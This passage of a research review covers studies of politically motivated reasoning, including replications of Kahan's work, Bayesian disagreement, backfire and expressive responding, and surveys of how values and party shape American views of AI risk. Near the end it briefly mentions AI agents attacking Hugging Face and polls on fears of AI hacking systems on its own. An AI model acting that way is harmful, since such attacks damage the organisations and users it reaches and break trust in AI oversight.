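For gun control alone, the pattern was slightly reversed. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and by 2 points among the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant. Only a fifth of participants, fewer than 500 people, saw the gun table, so that result is imprecise too. The pooled result across all five subjects is much stronger evidence.

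The replications support the first finding, that people are biased toward welcome answers, fairly well. Most of the larger studies found some bias of this kind, although the COVID-19 study is an exception. Support for the second finding, that clever people are more biased, is weak. It consists of one original study, a repeat by two of the same researchers and a little independent evidence. The largest independent test, which used the kind of sample Kahan had asked for, found no such effect.

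### How unbiased people can disagree

Two people can weigh evidence without any bias and still end up far apart. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4. Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way and shouldn't change the odds.

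Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is serious, and another thinks there is an 80% chance. Both read a study reporting that it is serious, and such a report is three times as likely if the danger is serious as if it is not.

| | Belief before | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
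| Believer | 80% | 4 | 3 | 12 | 92% |
| Sceptic who distrusts the source | 20% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |

If both trust the study, both become more worried, and the difference between them falls from 60 percentage points to 49. If the sceptic thinks the researchers would have reported danger whatever they found, his likelihood ratio is 1 and he stays at 20%. The believer still rises to 92%, so the difference grows to 72 points. An observer would see their beliefs diverge after reading the same study, even though both wanted only to be right.

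Distrust can also come from unbiased reasoning. Suppose neither person has heard of the laboratory that ran the study, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that it is competent. A competent laboratory reports the truth nine times in ten, and an incompetent one reports danger half the time regardless of the truth. When this laboratory reports danger, the sceptic's estimate of the probability of danger rises to 37% and the believer's rises to 90%.

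But their opinions of the laboratory diverge. The sceptic has heard something he considers unlikely, so his estimate that the laboratory is competent falls from 50% to 34%. The believer's estimate rises to 60%. If the laboratory then reports on an unrelated danger, its report will have a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 for the sceptic and 2.8 for the believer. Participants in Kahan's study of experts could have been reasoning this way.

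Kahan's definition of politically motivated reasoning, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre set it out, excludes such cases. It requires the likelihood ratio to depend on how welcome the conclusion is to the person's group. A different starting belief does not meet that condition, and neither does a different level of trust if the person based it on the source's record rather than on a wish to avoid its conclusions.

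Kahan also distinguishes identity protection from confirmation bias, in which people adjust the likelihood ratio they assign to new evidence to fit what they already believe. The two are easy to confuse because people's existing beliefs usually match their group's. On his account, the wish to agree with the group produces both the prior belief and the skewed ratio, so the prior belief only appears to cause the skew.

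### Why most experiments cannot separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would change only how welcome a conclusion is. Most published experiments change the conclusion itself, so they can also change how probable it seems to participants. For example, a liberal who reads that a gun ban increased crime may resist the claim, but the researchers cannot tell whether she does so because it is unwelcome to her group or because she thinks it improbable.

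Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020) that it is hard to separate the effect of political motivation from that of prior beliefs, because researchers can randomly assign the text a person reads but not the person's politics or the beliefs that go with them. James Druckman and Mary McGrath reach a similar conclusion about climate change in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019). People who want an accurate answer but consider climate scientists unreliable will dismiss their reports, as will people who are protecting an identity, so the same data fit both explanations.

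Kahan's table seems to avoid the problem because participants had to say which result the numbers supported, and prior beliefs about guns are irrelevant to that question. Connor and colleagues also consider such tables easier to interpret than studies of risk, where two people can reasonably weigh dangers and benefits differently.

But people who cannot work out the table have to guess, and many will presumably choose the answer that seems more likely to be true. Even a competent reader may doubt her own arithmetic when it gives an implausible result. Both responses would produce a political gap in the answers even if nobody had a political motive.

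Researchers can try to measure prior beliefs and control for them. When Stagnaro and colleagues did so, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1, while matching a person's prior belief separately added about 6 points. This is some of the better evidence that identity matters separately from belief. It isn't conclusive, because a survey question measures belief crudely, and whatever it misses may appear as an effect of identity.

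Yu and Opfer recruited 1,000 Americans online and found that the gap widened with numeracy when they sorted people by their existing views on gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. This suggests that numerate people may favour their existing opinions more than their party's. Stagnaro and colleagues tested for this in a more representative sample and found no sign of it. Yu and Opfer also registered their plan only after analysing the first 429 responses, which weakens the protection that registration is supposed to give.

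The same study tested how far difficulty explains the errors. Each participant saw the data both as a table and as a pair of horizontal lines, shaded to show the proportion of cities where crime had risen or fallen. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines, and the benefit was similar whether the data supported or contradicted the participant's politics. If participants were determined to reach the answer that suited their politics, a clearer display should have helped them little when the data contradicted that answer.

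Prior beliefs may themselves be the result of earlier motivated reasoning, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note, or they may be reasonable. Even with a perfect measure of those beliefs, researchers cannot distinguish the two possibilities in an experiment that begins with an adult's existing opinions. If they control for prior beliefs, they may remove part of the effect they are looking for, but if they don't, they may count ordinary disagreement as bias.

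A more direct approach is to measure how far people's beliefs fall from those an unbiased person would reach. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did this in a separate study, *Bayesian or Biased?* (2020). They asked Americans how likely certain politically charged claims were to be true, gave them imperfect but informative signals about whether the claims were true, and asked again. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate the correct new belief for each person's starting point.

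People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the correct belief, and the researchers found little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias. This counts against the claim about clever people in a different way from the table experiments, because the study measured what people believed afterwards instead of how they interpreted a set of numbers. But the participants knew how reliable the signal was. In real disputes, people have to decide for themselves how far to trust a source, and much of their disagreement is about that.

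### Do opponents move in opposite directions?

If people distort evidence enough to protect their identities, an argument against one of their beliefs might strengthen it. A study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) seemed to show this. They recruited Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, and gave them all the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. Each group found fault with the study that contradicted its view, and said afterwards that its view had become stronger.

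All of the students read the same mixed evidence, so the design had no comparison group to show how each study affected their opinions. It also relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock addressed the first weakness in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) by randomly assigning people to different information about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They did not find that unwelcome evidence strengthened the views it contradicted.

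Coppock gathered many more such experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). The usual result was parallel updating, in which people with opposing views move in the same direction when they see the same evidence. For example, a newspaper article in favour of a policy tends to make both supporters and opponents of the policy slightly more favourable to it. Most opponents still oppose it, because the changes are small compared with the distance between the two sides.

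Political scientists had also worried about a backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) reported that some conservatives became more confident that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with over 10,000 participants. They found no correction that reliably produced the effect.

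These results rule out an extreme version of motivated reasoning, but Kahan's theory does not depend on that version. Suppose the sceptic in the earlier example cuts the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5 because the conclusion embarrasses his friends. His estimate still rises from 20% to 27%, but it should have reached 43%. A researcher who looked only at the direction of change would call this parallel updating and miss the bias.

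Comparing the size of the changes does not solve the problem. Someone who goes from 50% to 55% has treated the evidence as weak, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Someone who goes from 90% to 95% has also moved five points, but with a ratio of about 2.1. Most persuasion experiments ask people how strongly they agree with a policy, and researchers cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from those answers.

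The nanotechnology experiment is compatible with parallel updating, even though opposed groups moved apart after reading the same text. The text covered both benefits and risks. People who move in the same direction when they read about either one alone can move in opposite directions when they read about both, if they differ in which they find more convincing.

### Do people believe what they tell a survey?

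All of these studies rely on people reporting what they think, but some people may instead give answers that show support for their party, which is called expressive responding. For example, a Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president may still say that it rose.

John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues tested for this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by paying some participants for correct answers. Democrats and Republicans usually answer the questions differently, such as whether the economy had improved under a particular president. Small payments reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid participants a smaller amount for saying they didn't know, the gap shrank by about four-fifths.

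The second result suggests that many people who give partisan answers don't know the correct answer, so they are neither lying nor expressing a firm belief. When they have nothing to lose by answering, they choose the answer that makes their side look better, but they say "don't know" if they are rewarded for it.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna obtained a similar result in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), which asked Americans about economic conditions. Payment reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, and so did an on-screen message asking people to answer as accurately as they could. Since the message offered no money, part of the gap in ordinary surveys may exist because people answer factual questions by giving their opinion of the president.

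Khanna and Sood (2018) then applied the method to Kahan's task. They showed people tables about gun laws and then told some of them that a correct answer would earn money. The offer came too late to affect how people first read the table, but it made some of them more accurate. Part of the apparent bias in reading the tables therefore came from people who had understood the table but gave the answer that suited their views.

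Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) also paid participants for accuracy and found that much of the partisan gap remained, which suggests that many partisans sincerely hold different beliefs about facts rather than pretending to. The results probably depend on the question, since people may know that unemployment fell but not whether a gun ban would reduce crime.

It's also unclear whether payment persuades people to report a belief they already held or makes them think harder and arrive at a new one. The second possibility fits Kahan's theory rather well, since people who usually lose little by being wrong might take more care when an error costs a dollar.

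Researchers can pay people for correct answers only when they know what the correct answers are. Nobody yet knows how much AI will help terrorists over the next ten years, so payments cannot show how much of the disagreement over misuse is sincere. Researchers could still use them for narrower questions, such as what a published test of a particular model found.

### What survives the criticism

Researchers on both sides of this argument accept that people's values are correlated with their beliefs about some risks. Surveys on guns and climate change found this correlation, and neither the replications nor the payment studies eliminated it. The payment studies do suggest that ordinary surveys exaggerate it, at least on questions where people can use their answers to show support for a party.

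Researchers agree less about the motive. The 9-point bias that Stagnaro and colleagues found is hard to explain by lack of skill, and it remained when they tried to account for prior beliefs. They regard it as support for some form of motivated processing. But the effect is modest, and the task was so difficult that many people were probably guessing. Differences in starting beliefs and trust would be enough to make two camps disagree about a danger, though it is also reasonable to suspect identity-protective cognition.

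The claim about clever people is the weakest of the three as an account of how people reason, though Kahan's 2012 survey still supports it as a description of American opinion on climate change. The best-informed people may simply have read more, from sources that they had reason to trust but their opponents did not. Education would then move people's beliefs further apart without making anyone less honest, and a well-informed person's confidence about a political fact would still depend partly on whose reports they had read.

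## Do cultural values predict what the public thinks of AI?

People's values correlate with their beliefs about guns and climate change, but not with their beliefs about most other dangers. Only surveys can show whether AI is more like climate change or food additives in this respect. The most direct attempt to find out was an early one, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022). It reports two surveys from spring 2021, one of 3,524 American adults and one of 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. The surveys covered AI in general and six uses of it, but not misuse.

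### Measuring values and attitudes in 2021

The team adapted its measures of individualism and egalitarianism from Kahan. In two small pilot surveys, people answered his short questionnaire inconsistently, so the team dropped the statements that opposed each value and kept four that expressed individualism and four that expressed egalitarianism. The results may therefore not be comparable with those of studies that used his full scales.

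They added two other values, risk aversion (caution in everyday life) and techno-skepticism. They measured techno-skepticism with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable".

Participants answered the questions about values before anyone mentioned AI. They then read a short definition of AI and answered five questions about it: whether it would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, whether it should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed", and whether the government should regulate it. They answered the same five questions about particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, driverless cars and weapons. Each use came with a two-sentence description that gave one hope and one worry about it.

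The team related the answers to one another with a structural equation model, which starts with a diagram of what the researchers think influences what. In this diagram, arrows ran from values and personal characteristics (such as age, income and political orientation) to perceived benefit, and from all of these to support for using or governing AI. A computer then found the strength of each arrow that best reproduced the correlations in the data.

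O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram with some of the arrows reversed can fit the same data equally well, so a good fit does not show that the arrows point the right way. They argue, reasonably, that AI was too minor a subject in 2021 to have changed anyone's view of equality or government. Their assumption that perceived benefit leads to support is less safe, because someone who already likes AI may call it beneficial for that reason.

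The team then removed every arrow leading from any of the four values and refitted the model. The table shows the share of the variation in the public's answers that each version explained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Answer | With values | Without values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 0.274 | 0.134 |
| AI will benefit society | 0.262 | 0.110 |
| AI should be used | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| AI should be carefully managed | 0.235 | 0.090 |
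| The government should regulate AI | 0.201 | 0.084 |

For four of the five answers, the model explained more than twice as much with values as without them. Adding values made almost no difference for the fifth, support for use, because values influence support partly through perceived benefit, which the model already included. If a woman's individualism leads her to expect that AI will benefit her, and she supports its use for that reason, the model can predict her support from her answer about benefit without a measure of her individualism. In the full model, about half of the influence of values and personal characteristics on support for use passed through perceived benefit.

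When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed cultural values from their model, it explained much less of the variation in support for regulation, because perceived benefit was only weakly related to that support and could not substitute for values. They also advise caution about the results on support for using AI, because their model fitted those answers less well.

The questions about benefit and use may also have measured nearly the same thing. Members of the public barely distinguished benefit to themselves from benefit to society, and their answers changed little from one use of AI to another. They may have been reporting a general feeling about AI, much as people's immediate emotional response explained most about their views of nanotechnology.

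The table does not show how much Kahan's worldviews contribute, because the team removed all four values together. One of the four, techno-skepticism, overlaps with opinions about AI. Someone who agrees that technology has become dangerous and unmanageable will unsurprisingly expect less benefit from AI. There is a similar problem with views on regulation, which were more closely related to individualism and political orientation than to perceived benefit, because Kahan's individualism statements are themselves partly about government.

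One result does not have this problem. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and were less willing to see it used, but they were also less willing to have the government regulate it. City dwellers and people with high incomes tended to see more benefit for themselves and to want more regulation. So a person's enthusiasm for AI is a poor predictor of whether they want the government to regulate it. If disliking regulation made people think well of what would be regulated, conservatives should have viewed AI favorably. This is only weak evidence against solution aversion, though, because seeing little benefit in a technology is different from seeing danger in it.

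### Why were egalitarians more favourable?

Individualists were more favourable to AI than other people, as they are to most technologies. Egalitarians were also more favourable, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Based on Kahan's theory, we would expect egalitarians to be suspicious of a technology that large companies sell for profit.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may expect automated systems to weaken the hierarchies that egalitarians object to. A job applicant who fears a prejudiced manager, for example, might prefer that a computer read her application. The researchers point out that many AI developers would disagree with her, because they know automated decisions can be unfair too.

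The researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought this, so the explanation has to be judged by how well it fits the other results. It fits hiring or lending better than warfare, yet egalitarian members of the public were also more favourable to AI weapons. The researchers suggest that, in this case, people noticed the promise in the description to put fewer service members in danger. Needing a separate explanation for weapons makes the first one less convincing, though not worthless.

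Among the students, egalitarians were less favourable to AI weapons. The students had probably heard more than the general public about the campaign against such weapons within the AI profession. If so, egalitarians in the general public may have supported AI weapons because they had not yet heard the arguments that usually persuade people like them. Their support could disappear as they hear more.

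The questionnaire may be partly responsible. Agreeing with any of the four egalitarianism statements now counted as egalitarian, so people who tend to agree with statements would score as egalitarians, and they might also give agreeable answers about AI. This tendency would also help explain the at least equally surprising finding that cautious people were more favourable to AI. It cannot explain everything, because people who agreed with the techno-skeptical statements were less favourable. The team found only minor differences when it repeated the analysis without the least attentive participants, about a quarter of the public sample, but attentive people can also tend to agree with statements.

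### Students and the public

The students viewed AI much more favorably than the public did. On five-point scales, they scored 1.17 points higher on support for its use, 1.04 higher on perceived benefit to themselves and 0.82 higher on perceived benefit to society. They also scored 0.28 points higher on support for managing AI carefully, but the two groups supported government regulation almost equally.

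O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call the students experts, but only about 12% worked directly in AI, though most worked in software or another technical field. The students distinguished more between uses of AI than the public did. They overwhelmingly supported driverless cars and medical diagnosis, which divided the public, but were wary of weapons and predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur.

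The students' training could explain their enthusiasm for AI, but they also differed from the public in many other ways. About 81% were men and nearly half were Asian. They were younger, richer, less individualist, less cautious, somewhat more egalitarian and much less techno-skeptical. Most of these differences would lead one to expect more support for AI, even among people who had never studied it.

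Professional interest is another possible explanation, but the team suspect that the students' backgrounds and values matter more. People who hope to earn a living from AI may persuade themselves that it is good for the world, and the students were especially favourable to two uses with great commercial promise. They rated driverless cars 1.29 points higher than the public did on benefit to society, and automating labour 0.76 points higher. But they thought slightly worse than the public of systems that recommend news and products, which also earn the industry a great deal.

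One exception is weak evidence for that conclusion. A student who hopes to design robots loses nothing by criticising a news feed, and someone who has studied how a news feed works may have good reasons to dislike it. Training gives people knowledge and a financial interest at about the same time, so comparing students with the public cannot separate the effects of the two.

The student sample was too small for the full model, so the team used simpler regressions to relate students' values to their support for AI. The relationships were generally in the same direction as among the public. Students' values were still related to their views of AI despite their technical education, though this analysis was exploratory and the weapons result shows that the direction of the relationship could change.

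### Conservatism and perceived risk

Other researchers have studied ordinary political ideology. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, report five studies of Americans. The first three test whether conservatives are more averse to AI, and the last two test ways to reduce that aversion.

In the first study, 400 people rated how risky it was to rely on AI for diagnosing diseases and driving cars, and how comfortable they would be relying on it. More socially conservative people thought both uses were riskier and felt less comfortable with them. Once the researchers took perceived risk into account, conservatism no longer predicted comfort. This would be expected if conservatives avoid AI because they think it is dangerous, but people may also call something risky because they are already uncomfortable with it.

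The relationship was weak, with conservatism alone explaining 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort. Participants had also just read that AI might put people out of work or decide to hurt humans, which could have worried conservatives more than liberals. The next two studies left that warning out.

In the second study, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from flying a plane to judging jokes. Conservatives were less trusting when the task had serious consequences, but not when it was trivial. For the serious tasks, the correlation between conservatism and trust was tiny, at about −0.04. The reported margins of error are about what they would be if each of the roughly 11,000 ratings came from a different person, so the result looks more certain than it should.

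In the third and stronger study, Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to consider AI either for driving a car or for recommending music. Conservatives thought the AI-driven car was riskier than liberals did (a standardised coefficient of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), but they did not think the music recommendations were riskier.

The researchers then tried to persuade conservatives with arguments for medical AI that appealed to values conservatives are thought to hold. In the fourth study, they argued that AI would reduce the number of infected people. Conservatives found this no more persuasive than an argument about fair access to care, and liberals found it less persuasive. A fifth study, of 200 conservatives, added appeals to patriotism and tradition, which also had no effect.

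Castelo and Ward explain their results by a general sensitivity to threat, which psychologists have often attributed to conservatives. But if conservatives were more alert to danger in general, hierarchical individualists should worry more about climate change and guns than they do.

In the 2021 survey, conservatives were less favourable to AI in general but more favourable to its use in predictive policing and weapons, where a mistake can deprive someone of liberty or life. Serious consequences alone therefore do not put conservatives off. They seem to care more about who would use the system and for what, as Douglas and Wildavsky would have predicted.

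Castelo and Ward mention a possibility closer to cultural cognition. Conservatives may see the companies that make AI as liberal and hostile to them, and distrust AI for that reason. Their studies cannot rule this out. If this is the reason, conservatives' opinion of AI could change with their opinion of the companies, or with the companies' politics.

Both surveys suggest that the American right had no single view of AI. Social conservatives tended to be more wary of it, while individualists tended to be more enthusiastic. Many people on the right are both, so these tendencies would partly cancel out in a comparison of left and right, leaving little difference between the two sides.

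### Do the patterns hold in newer surveys?

All of this research was done before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had knowingly talked to an AI system. More recent surveys cover more countries and people with more experience of AI, but they generally use other measures of values, so they are not strict replications.

The largest survey is the World Values Survey, which asked people in 24 countries in 2024 and 2025 whether AI was good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people. About 57% of those who gave a judgement said that AI was good. The study sorted all the respondents into eleven groups of people with similar values and social positions, without using their answers about AI, and then compared the groups' opinions of AI.

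The groups differed only modestly. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49% in one group of religious traditionalists to 62% in a group of secular individualists, and was just over 60% in three other religious groups. Group membership explained only 0.7% of the variation in opinion. If AI divided cultural groups the way climate change does in the United States, one would expect some groups to be mostly for it and others mostly against.

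A person's values can still help predict their opinion of AI. A computer model that used the answers to 287 individual questions about values, trust and personal circumstances did much better. Given one person who thought AI good and one who thought it bad, it correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful question by far was whether science and technology make the world better or worse. It was also the most consistent predictor when Flanders and Nungsari analysed each country separately.

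Optimism about science therefore predicts views of AI much as techno-skepticism did in 2021. Both findings have the same weakness, since we would expect people who think well of technology to think well of AI. Still, the result suggests that the public judges AI largely as another technology, and less as a contest between ways of life.

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found that concern about AI varied with trust in science, experience of using a chatbot, and whether people preferred caution or unrestricted innovation.

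The World Values Survey may also help to explain why egalitarians were favourable to AI in 2021. In its most secular and socially liberal group, supporters of economic redistribution were less favourable to AI, but across the whole sample, people who welcomed immigration or supported access to contraception tended to be more favourable. Kahan's scale is mostly about race and sex, so the egalitarians it identifies could favour AI because they are socially liberal, while people who care most about the distribution of wealth are less favourable.

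This explanation is tentative. Flanders and Nungsari describe their work as exploratory, and it had not been peer-reviewed when they released it. The make-up of their groups also changed considerably when they changed the sorting method. The only difference between groups that appeared in every version was the strength of the link with optimism about science.

The American pattern holds even less well outside the rich countries. People in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco were on average more religious and less optimistic about science than people elsewhere in the survey. Yet 66% of those who gave a judgement thought AI was good for humanity, a higher share than in either of the other two groups of countries. When trained on the other countries, the researchers' model did little better than guessing in any of these four. Fewer people there gave a judgement, so those who did may not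 have been typical.

The survey questions may be part of the problem. Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues compared answers to the same cultural theory questions in Arkansas and Seoul, and found that the answers on hierarchy were not consistent in Seoul. If those questions do not measure a single outlook in South Korea, a weak link there between hierarchy and opinions of AI would be little evidence against the theory.

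Opinions about AI regulation are more closely related to specific attitudes than to left-right ideology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between schemes of regulation. Ideology did not strongly predict their choices, but people who favoured international cooperation preferred international rules, and those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity put more weight on safety.

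Trust in institutions also predicts views on AI policy. In a national American survey from 2023, people who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). Asking about each institution separately can also identify people who distrust both, whom Kahan's individualism scale tends to miss.

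Conservatives' wariness of AI in 2021 may not have lasted. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists. None of these later studies repeated the comparison of driverless cars with music recommendations, so they do not refute Castelo and Ward, but they make it harder to treat aversion to AI as a settled part of conservative identity.

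### What the surveys did not ask

Most of these surveys asked each person about values and AI only once. To learn whether values come first, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly and see whether those who were individualists one year became more favourable to AI the next. Even then, something else, such as a new job, might have changed both their values and their views of AI.

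A more serious gap is that people gave opinions on whether AI is beneficial, risky or in need of regulation, which are different from beliefs about misuse. A nurse may think that AI will do a great deal of good in hospitals but will also help someone make a weapon, while her neighbour may think it useless and therefore harmless. A survey about benefits would record the nurse as more favourable, although she is more worried about misuse.

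The 2021 survey came closest with driverless cars, since its description of them mentioned that someone might hack them. But the questions were about whether the cars would be beneficial and whether people should use them. A participant could support them because he thought hacking was unlikely, thought engineers would prevent it, or accepted the danger for the sake of fewer accidents. His answer would be the same in each case, although only the first two reasons are beliefs about attack and defence.

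## Are beliefs about AI risk dividing along party lines?

Researchers have seldom repeated their surveys of cultural worldviews, so those surveys cannot show how opinion about AI has changed. Pollsters have asked Americans about both AI and their party far more often, and these polls, which go back to 2021, show a large change. Party is a cruder measure than Kahan's scales, since a Republican may be an individualist, a hierarchist, both or neither.

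### Concern about AI changed sides

Every year the Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses, so its figures are more trustworthy than those of most online polls. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party who were more concerned than excited, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of it:

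| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Level |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT introduced millions of people to the technology, concern about AI rose by similar amounts in both parties, 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. After 2023, concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats.

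Most of the later change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern did not change significantly among moderates in either party.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the same reversal on a different question. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%, so the change does not show in the national average. The Rutgers sample was not random, but its results agree with Pew's, which is reassuring.

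Democrats have become more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs, while Republican views have barely changed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Two years later, the Democratic figure had risen to 75% and the Republican figure was 68%.

### Different dangers, different gaps

The size of the partisan gap in these polls varies a great deal with the danger in question and the wording of the poll, so even taken together they don't show that the parties are splitting over the dangers of AI in general.

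In two polls, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see AI as a threat to humanity. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten humanity's future. In October 2026, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap was more than twice as large in the second poll, perhaps partly because the questions differed. A person can think that AI threatens humanity without thinking extinction at all likely. The wording affects the totals even more. Among all Americans, 56% believed AI would threaten humanity's future, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Goddard's *China Fears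 Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity.

Polls about the speed of AI development are just as hard to compare. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found a much wider gap. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports the figures as 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Opinion may have diverged over the summer, after AI agents attacked Hugging Face and President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, or the two pollsters may have asked different people different questions.

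Comparisons within a single poll are safer. In the October poll, majorities of every party saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Among Democrats, 68% worried about losing the ability to make decisions without AI, compared with 55% of Republicans. The two parties differed most on economic inequality, at 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, shows a similar pattern. Among Democrats, 58% expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 37% of Republicans. The gap was 16 points for jobs and 9 for privacy. The parties did not differ on medical research, where 57% of each expected AI to help. They seem to differ most about AI when the question resembles something they already argued about, such as pollution or the distribution of wealth.

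Hacking is the item closest to misuse, and its result suggests that people in more than one party fear misuse. But "AI hacking" could mean a criminal using a model or a model acting on its own, and nobody asked whether defenders could cope.

Different general questions about AI can also show very different party gaps at about the same time. In an NBC News poll from early March 2026, 56% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans had negative feelings about AI, a gap of 23 points, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). In Annenberg's survey of February and March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, a gap of 7 points. Feelings about AI probably include feelings about the people who sell it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gap in October 2025, when 49% of Democrats and 47% of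 Republicans rated AI's risk to society as high.

### Agreement on regulation, disagreement about China

Republicans became less worried about AI without turning against regulation. Eichen and colleagues found that 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation in April 2025, and Rutgers found 57% on a similar question in the summer of 2026. Among Democrats, the figures were 66% and 62%. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Republicans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% in the spring to 58% in the summer, and the share of Democrats rose from 77% to 80%.

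This fits poorly with solution aversion, which would require Republicans to dislike the remedy. It also fits poorly with the idea that beliefs about danger produce policy preferences, since only one of them changed. People may want rules for a technology they like, as they do for cars. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that even among people who expected AI to have a very positive impact, 43% said the government had done too little.

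The agreement comes partly from vague questions. Someone who wants a single law on children's chatbots can say the government has done "too little" so far, and so can someone who wants to license every large model. Eichen and colleagues also report that party had no significant effect on support for regulation once they adjusted for ideology and demographics. But ideology and party overlap so heavily that adjusting for ideology removes much of what people mean by a partisan divide.

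The parties disagree more when questions are more specific. Fox News (2026) reports a May poll in which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

Pollsters have asked about competition with China for longer. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI development, asked voters to choose between racing to build extremely powerful AI first and a "careful controlled approach". Three-quarters of voters in each party chose caution, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The question described caution as withholding tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, which made it hard to reject. It also assumed that AI would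 produce such tools, so the answers show what voters wanted done about misuse but not how likely they thought it was.

By December 2025, eight in ten voters still preferred careful AI development to fast development, though Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that Democrats favored caution more than Republicans did. In the Politico poll of September 2026, Americans were split over whether to slow down if it meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a similar partisan difference in the Associated Press poll, although most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. So two people can see the same danger in AI but disagree about slowing down because one of them sees a greater danger in China.

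### Is the gap really about people's jobs?

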